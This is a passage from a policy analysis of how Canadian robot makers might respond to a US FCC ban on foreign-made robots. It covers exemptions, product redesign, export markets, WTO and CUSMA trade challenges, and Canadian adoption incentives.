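Waiting makes sense if it helps a company fund an exemption application or an American production line, but it's a gamble if the company is only hoping that the ban will end. Robert Little, the former Novanta strategist, told Manufacturing Dive that the government might lift the restrictions within a few years. But exemption applications close on 1 January 2028, so a company that waits past that date and guesses wrong could lose its chance to apply.

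A company could also redesign its robot to fall outside the legal definition. This works best when the customer doesn't need the robot to travel. NIO Robotics, the Montreal start-up developing mobile platforms that finish surfaces, might be able to sell American factories a fixed arm or a gantry that does the same job. The customer would have to bring each part to the machine, which is practical for car doors but not for an aircraft fuselage.

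Removing the data connection is less promising. A warehouse robot without one couldn't easily receive orders or coordinate with the rest of its fleet. A technician would have to install security patches by hand, so the redesign could make the robot less secure.

The definition could also change after a company has paid for a redesign. Evan Beard of Standard Bots, which makes robot arms in New York, has argued that the FCC should list fixed industrial arms too, according to Manufacturing Dive. That would help Beard's company but hurt Mecademic, Kinova and any company that had redesigned its robot to avoid the current rule. There is no sign that the government plans to make this change.

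### Selling to American robot makers

Canadian companies can sell grippers, robotic hands or navigation software to American manufacturers without an exemption. They could also license a complete design to an American factory, since the content test doesn't depend on where the engineers work. The Canadian company would keep its engineering jobs and collect a fee on each robot, but the American factory would get the production jobs and probably most of the revenue.

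The content test limits how much Canadian parts makers can sell, because it caps the foreign share of an American robot's parts. Canadian gripper makers have to compete for that share with suppliers of Asian motors and batteries, which are often harder to replace. Software suppliers may have an advantage because the test doesn't clearly count software as a component.

Suppliers also need to check their own electronics. In October, the FCC barred two products from sale because they contained logic-bearing parts from HiSilicon, a Huawei subsidiary, according to Wiley's *Covered List Roundup*. A Canadian controller with a similar part could keep an American customer's robot off the US market.

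### Selling outside the United States

The United States accounts for only 18% of world consumption in the robot categories that IDC (2026) tracks in depth, while Europe accounts for more than twice as much. These figures are a poor guide to how much Canadian companies could sell in Europe, because they include household cleaning robots, which probably make up much of the total and which few Canadian companies make. IDC also expects Chinese companies to sell more in Europe because of the US ban, so Canadian humanoid makers would face their cheapest competitors there.

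Canadian companies could benefit from European reluctance to buy American products, especially in defence. Sanctuary AI's chief financial officer, Philip Smith, told Hemmadi that military and civilian customers have much the same problems, typically labour shortages and low productivity. The Canadian military could also be a useful first customer, and Frances Allen, a retired general, suggested it could recommend good Canadian products to allies.

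Small companies can't depend on such contracts, though. Jackson complained of slow procurement and long gaps between projects. A start-up with a year of cash left might run out before the military finishes evaluating its robot.

### What Ottawa has said and done since July

There is no clear public evidence of a federal plan for the companies affected by the ban. Smith's article of 6 August doesn't report any response from Ottawa. *Canada, Mexico Press Trump to Renew USMCA Trade Pact* (Percival, 2026) describes Prime Minister Mark Carney's meeting with President Trump on 18 November but doesn't mention robots. A minister, department or parliamentary committee may have addressed the ban elsewhere, or officials may have raised it privately.

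The November meeting lasted just under 20 minutes and was about the wider trade dispute. Carney pressed Trump to renew CUSMA and move ahead with a separate deal with Canada. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer also attended. They are responsible for negotiating over robotics tariffs, so Ottawa could raise the FCC ban with them in those talks, although neither can grant an exemption.

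Canada has little goodwill with the US to draw on. In September, Greer blamed Canada's counter-tariffs for the latest American escalation, according to Global News' *Jamieson Greer blames Canada for U.S. hitting back over counter-tariffs*. The 50% US duties apply to about US$20 billion of Canadian goods, as Mendoza (2026) reports in *North America Trade Deal Faces Yearly Review*. Robotics is a small industry by comparison, so Canadian negotiators may be unwilling to concede much for it.

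### Could Canadian-made robots get a class exemption?

The Department of War can exempt a class of robots as well as a single model. The wording quoted in the FCC fact sheet doesn't prevent the department from defining a class by country, but the department hasn't done so for any product.

The group exemptions for Pentagon-vetted and domestic drones, which the FCC (2026) extended on 21 July, are a partial precedent. The Pentagon made these decisions itself, so individual manufacturers didn't have to submit manufacturing plans. But European drone makers such as Air6 and Verity had to get approval individually.

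Canada has an unusually good argument because US law already treats it as part of the American defence industry for some purposes:

- Under defence production-sharing arrangements dating from the 1950s, Canadian companies can compete for many US military contracts on much the same terms as American ones.
- Congress includes Canada in the "national technology and industrial base", the group of countries whose industries it expects to support the US military. The other members are the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand.
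- The Defense Production Act, which lets the government invest in military supply chains, has counted companies working in Canada as "domestic sources". In 2024, the Pentagon used the Act to fund two Canadian mining companies, Fortune Minerals and Lomiko Metals.

These arrangements are directly relevant to the US government's concern about foreign supply chains. It would be inconsistent for the department to fund a Canadian mine as a trusted source of supply and then reject a Canadian robot as a supply risk. The arrangements are much less relevant to hacking, so Ottawa would have to offer something more, such as independent security tests for every exempt model.

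The exemption would also need a content rule to keep out Chinese robots finished in Ontario. The rule could require that a robot be made in Canada or the United States, with more than 65% of its component costs coming from the two countries combined. The Ontario robot with 80% American parts, which fails the current test, would pass. TP7 might not, because it buys so much of its hardware overseas.

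The strongest reason to expect a refusal is that the department wants factories in the United States. The official who signed the July drone decision runs the department's industrial base policy. Canada's defence ties also didn't stop the United States from putting national security tariffs on Canadian steel and aluminum in 2018, which it didn't lift until the following year.

Even a successful exemption request might not give companies enough certainty to invest. Both drone exemptions are temporary, and a company wouldn't build a factory in Ontario meant to run for ten years based on a one-year exemption.

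Ottawa could make a narrower request, that the department count Canadian parts as domestic in robots assembled in the United States. The department might be more willing to agree to this, since it would still get the American factories it wants. Robotiq and other parts makers would benefit, but Mirsee, which builds complete humanoids in Ontario, would have another reason to move its assembly line to the United States.

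Asking costs little, and Ottawa should probably do it. But companies shouldn't delay their own applications in the hope of a national exemption.

### A trade challenge

Canada could argue that the ban breaks several World Trade Organization (WTO) rules. The WTO's main agreement on goods, the GATT, requires countries to treat imported products no less favorably than similar domestic ones. The robot listing treats imports less favorably, since a robot made in Ohio can go on sale when an identical one made in Ontario can't. The GATT also restricts import bans and rules that require a set share of domestic content. CUSMA incorporates the central GATT rules on equal treatment and import restrictions, so Canada could make a similar case under either agreement.

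The difficulty is the national security exception in GATT Article XXI. It lets a country take action that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, but only in certain circumstances, such as war or another "emergency in international relations". The United States says it alone can judge whether the exception applies. WTO panels disagreed in 2022, when they ruled against the American steel and aluminum tariffs because they found no such emergency.

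Canada could use that reasoning against the robot ban. Washington might call its rivalry with China an emergency, but it would have trouble explaining why that required banning robots from Ontario. The United States could still avoid a binding result by appealing, as it did in the steel cases. The WTO's appeals body stopped hearing cases in December 2019 because the United States had blocked new appointments, so an appeal leaves the dispute unresolved.

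CUSMA avoids that problem, but its security exception is broader. Article 32.2 also covers measures that a country "considers necessary" for its essential security, and it doesn't list the circumstances that qualify. A panel might be able to review only whether the United States was acting in good faith. The US government's stated aim of moving factories would help Canada argue that the United States acted in bad faith, but the determination also gives security reasons that a panel would be reluctant to dismiss.

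| | CUSMA | WTO |
|---|---|---|
| Security exception | No list of qualifying circumstances | Limited to listed circumstances |
| Time to a ruling on paper | About 10 months | About a year |
| Time in an earlier case | 16 months, on the content rules for cars | More than four years, on steel and aluminum |
| What the United States could do after losing | Refuse to comply and accept Canadian retaliation | Appeal to a body that can't hear the case |

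Canada and Mexico won the CUSMA case on cars in December 2022, but the United States still hadn't changed its approach two years later. Winning gives Canada the right to retaliate, usually with tariffs. Given how the United States reacted to Canada's counter-tariffs in September, that right may be of little use.

Canada could make a different claim under CUSMA, that the ban, even if legal, takes away benefits Canada reasonably expected from the agreement. This would avoid much of the argument over security, but the most Canada could expect is compensation, and the ban could stay in place.

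A start-up that needs American sales next year can't wait for any of these cases. Ottawa might still file one to gain leverage in negotiations.

### The state of the CUSMA review

On 1 July 2026, the United States declined to extend CUSMA, citing the deal's "shortcomings" (Van Dyk, 2026, *U.S. rejects CUSMA renewal, triggers annual review process, cites deal's 'shortcomings'*). An extension would have kept the agreement in force until 2042, but without one it runs until 2036. Global News' *What happens to CUSMA on July 1?* explains that the three countries can hold annual reviews for up to a decade. They can agree to extend the agreement at any point, but any of them can leave on six months' notice.

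Days after the American decision, the Canadian government said the next steps were still significantly uncertain, as Bergeron (2026) reported in *LeBlanc says Canada seeking clarity after U.S. opts for annual CUSMA review*. By late July, the United States was negotiating separately with Canada and Mexico, according to Reuters' *Separate U.S. talks with Canada, Mexico test North America's trilateral trade pact* (2026). In November, Carney described the talks with the United States as "two steps forward, one step back", and said Canada wouldn't sign a deal just to end the dispute.

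Canada can use the CUSMA review to bring up the robot ban, but renewing the agreement wouldn't be enough to change the ban, because CUSMA was already in force when the FCC listed Canadian robots. To help companies like Mirsee, a new agreement would need specific terms on Covered List exemptions or on counting Canadian content as domestic.

### Selling more robots at home

Ryan Gariepy of the Canadian Robotics Council wants Canada to respond by using more robots from any country. Gariepy told Smith that Canadian factories could then buy "the best robots in the world, from everybody," while Canadian robot makers could measure themselves against the best competitors.

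Canada has room to use more robots. It ranks 18th among peer nations for robot adoption, and Unpublished's *As AI moves into the physical world, is Canada missing the boat* (2026) reports that it lags especially outside the auto industry. The council's research, as summarized by the University of Toronto Robotics Institute, found that many Canadian businesses don't understand how robots could help them because they have few local examples to learn from. The council recommends a library of successful projects, networks for sharing knowledge, and government incentives for training and new equipment.

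Adopting more robots would make Canadian factories more productive, but it wouldn't necessarily save Canadian robot makers. Toyota's Canadian manufacturing arm recently signed a commercial agreement with Agility Robotics, an American humanoid maker, according to Annex Business Media's *CRC says defence strategy contains significant implementation gap*. That agreement doesn't directly benefit Canadian companies such as Mirsee and Sanctuary AI.

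The Canadian market is also small. If Tamarack had expected to sell 100 of its new T2 robots a year in the United States and 10 in Canada, it would have to sell 60 a year in Canada to replace half of the lost American sales. Higher Canadian adoption could help Tamarack survive while it waits for an exemption, but it would hardly replace the American market.

The November 2025 federal budget included plans to let manufacturers deduct the full cost of new machinery in the first year. On a $50,000 robot, a company with a 25% tax rate would save $12,500 in tax that year instead of over several years. The total saving is the same, so the measure helps with cash flow but doesn't make the robot cheaper. It does little for a company with no taxable profits.

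Ottawa also announced a $5 billion Strategic Response Fund in September 2025 for companies affected by tariffs. It is unclear whether the fund would help a robot maker affected by an FCC ban, since the ban isn't a tariff. A further $6.6 billion strategy is meant to help smaller Canadian companies enter the defence industry, but the robotics council sees a "significant implementation gap" in the government's defence industrial plans. Ottawa could do more for Canadian robot makers by ordering their robots for military bases, hospitals and public works, because start-ups need customers as well as grants.

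The main objection to Gariepy's plan is security, because a Unitree robot with a serious flaw is as dangerous in a Canadian factory as in an American one. Canada already banned Huawei and ZTE from 5G networks in 2022, and Ontario barred Chinese drones from government and provincial police use in May 2026, according to iPhone in Canada's *The US Just Banned New Chinese Robot Vacuums and Mowers*. But the article notes that these measures covered infrastructure and government buyers, and that Canada has no equivalent of the US robot ban.

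Buying large numbers of Chinese robots could also weaken Canada's case for a class exemption. US officials might worry that Chinese parts would enter Canadian products, or that Canadian factories supplying the US military would become easier to spy on. Trump's trade adviser, Peter Navarro, has already criticized Canada's efforts to build closer economic ties with China, according to Percival.

Ottawa could reduce this conflict by keeping high-risk robots out of military sites, critical infrastructure and defence factories, and by subsidizing only models that pass an independent security test. A bakery could still buy a cheap Chinese robot with its own money. Canadian robot makers would have to pass the same test, which would cost them money but give them evidence to show the Department of War.
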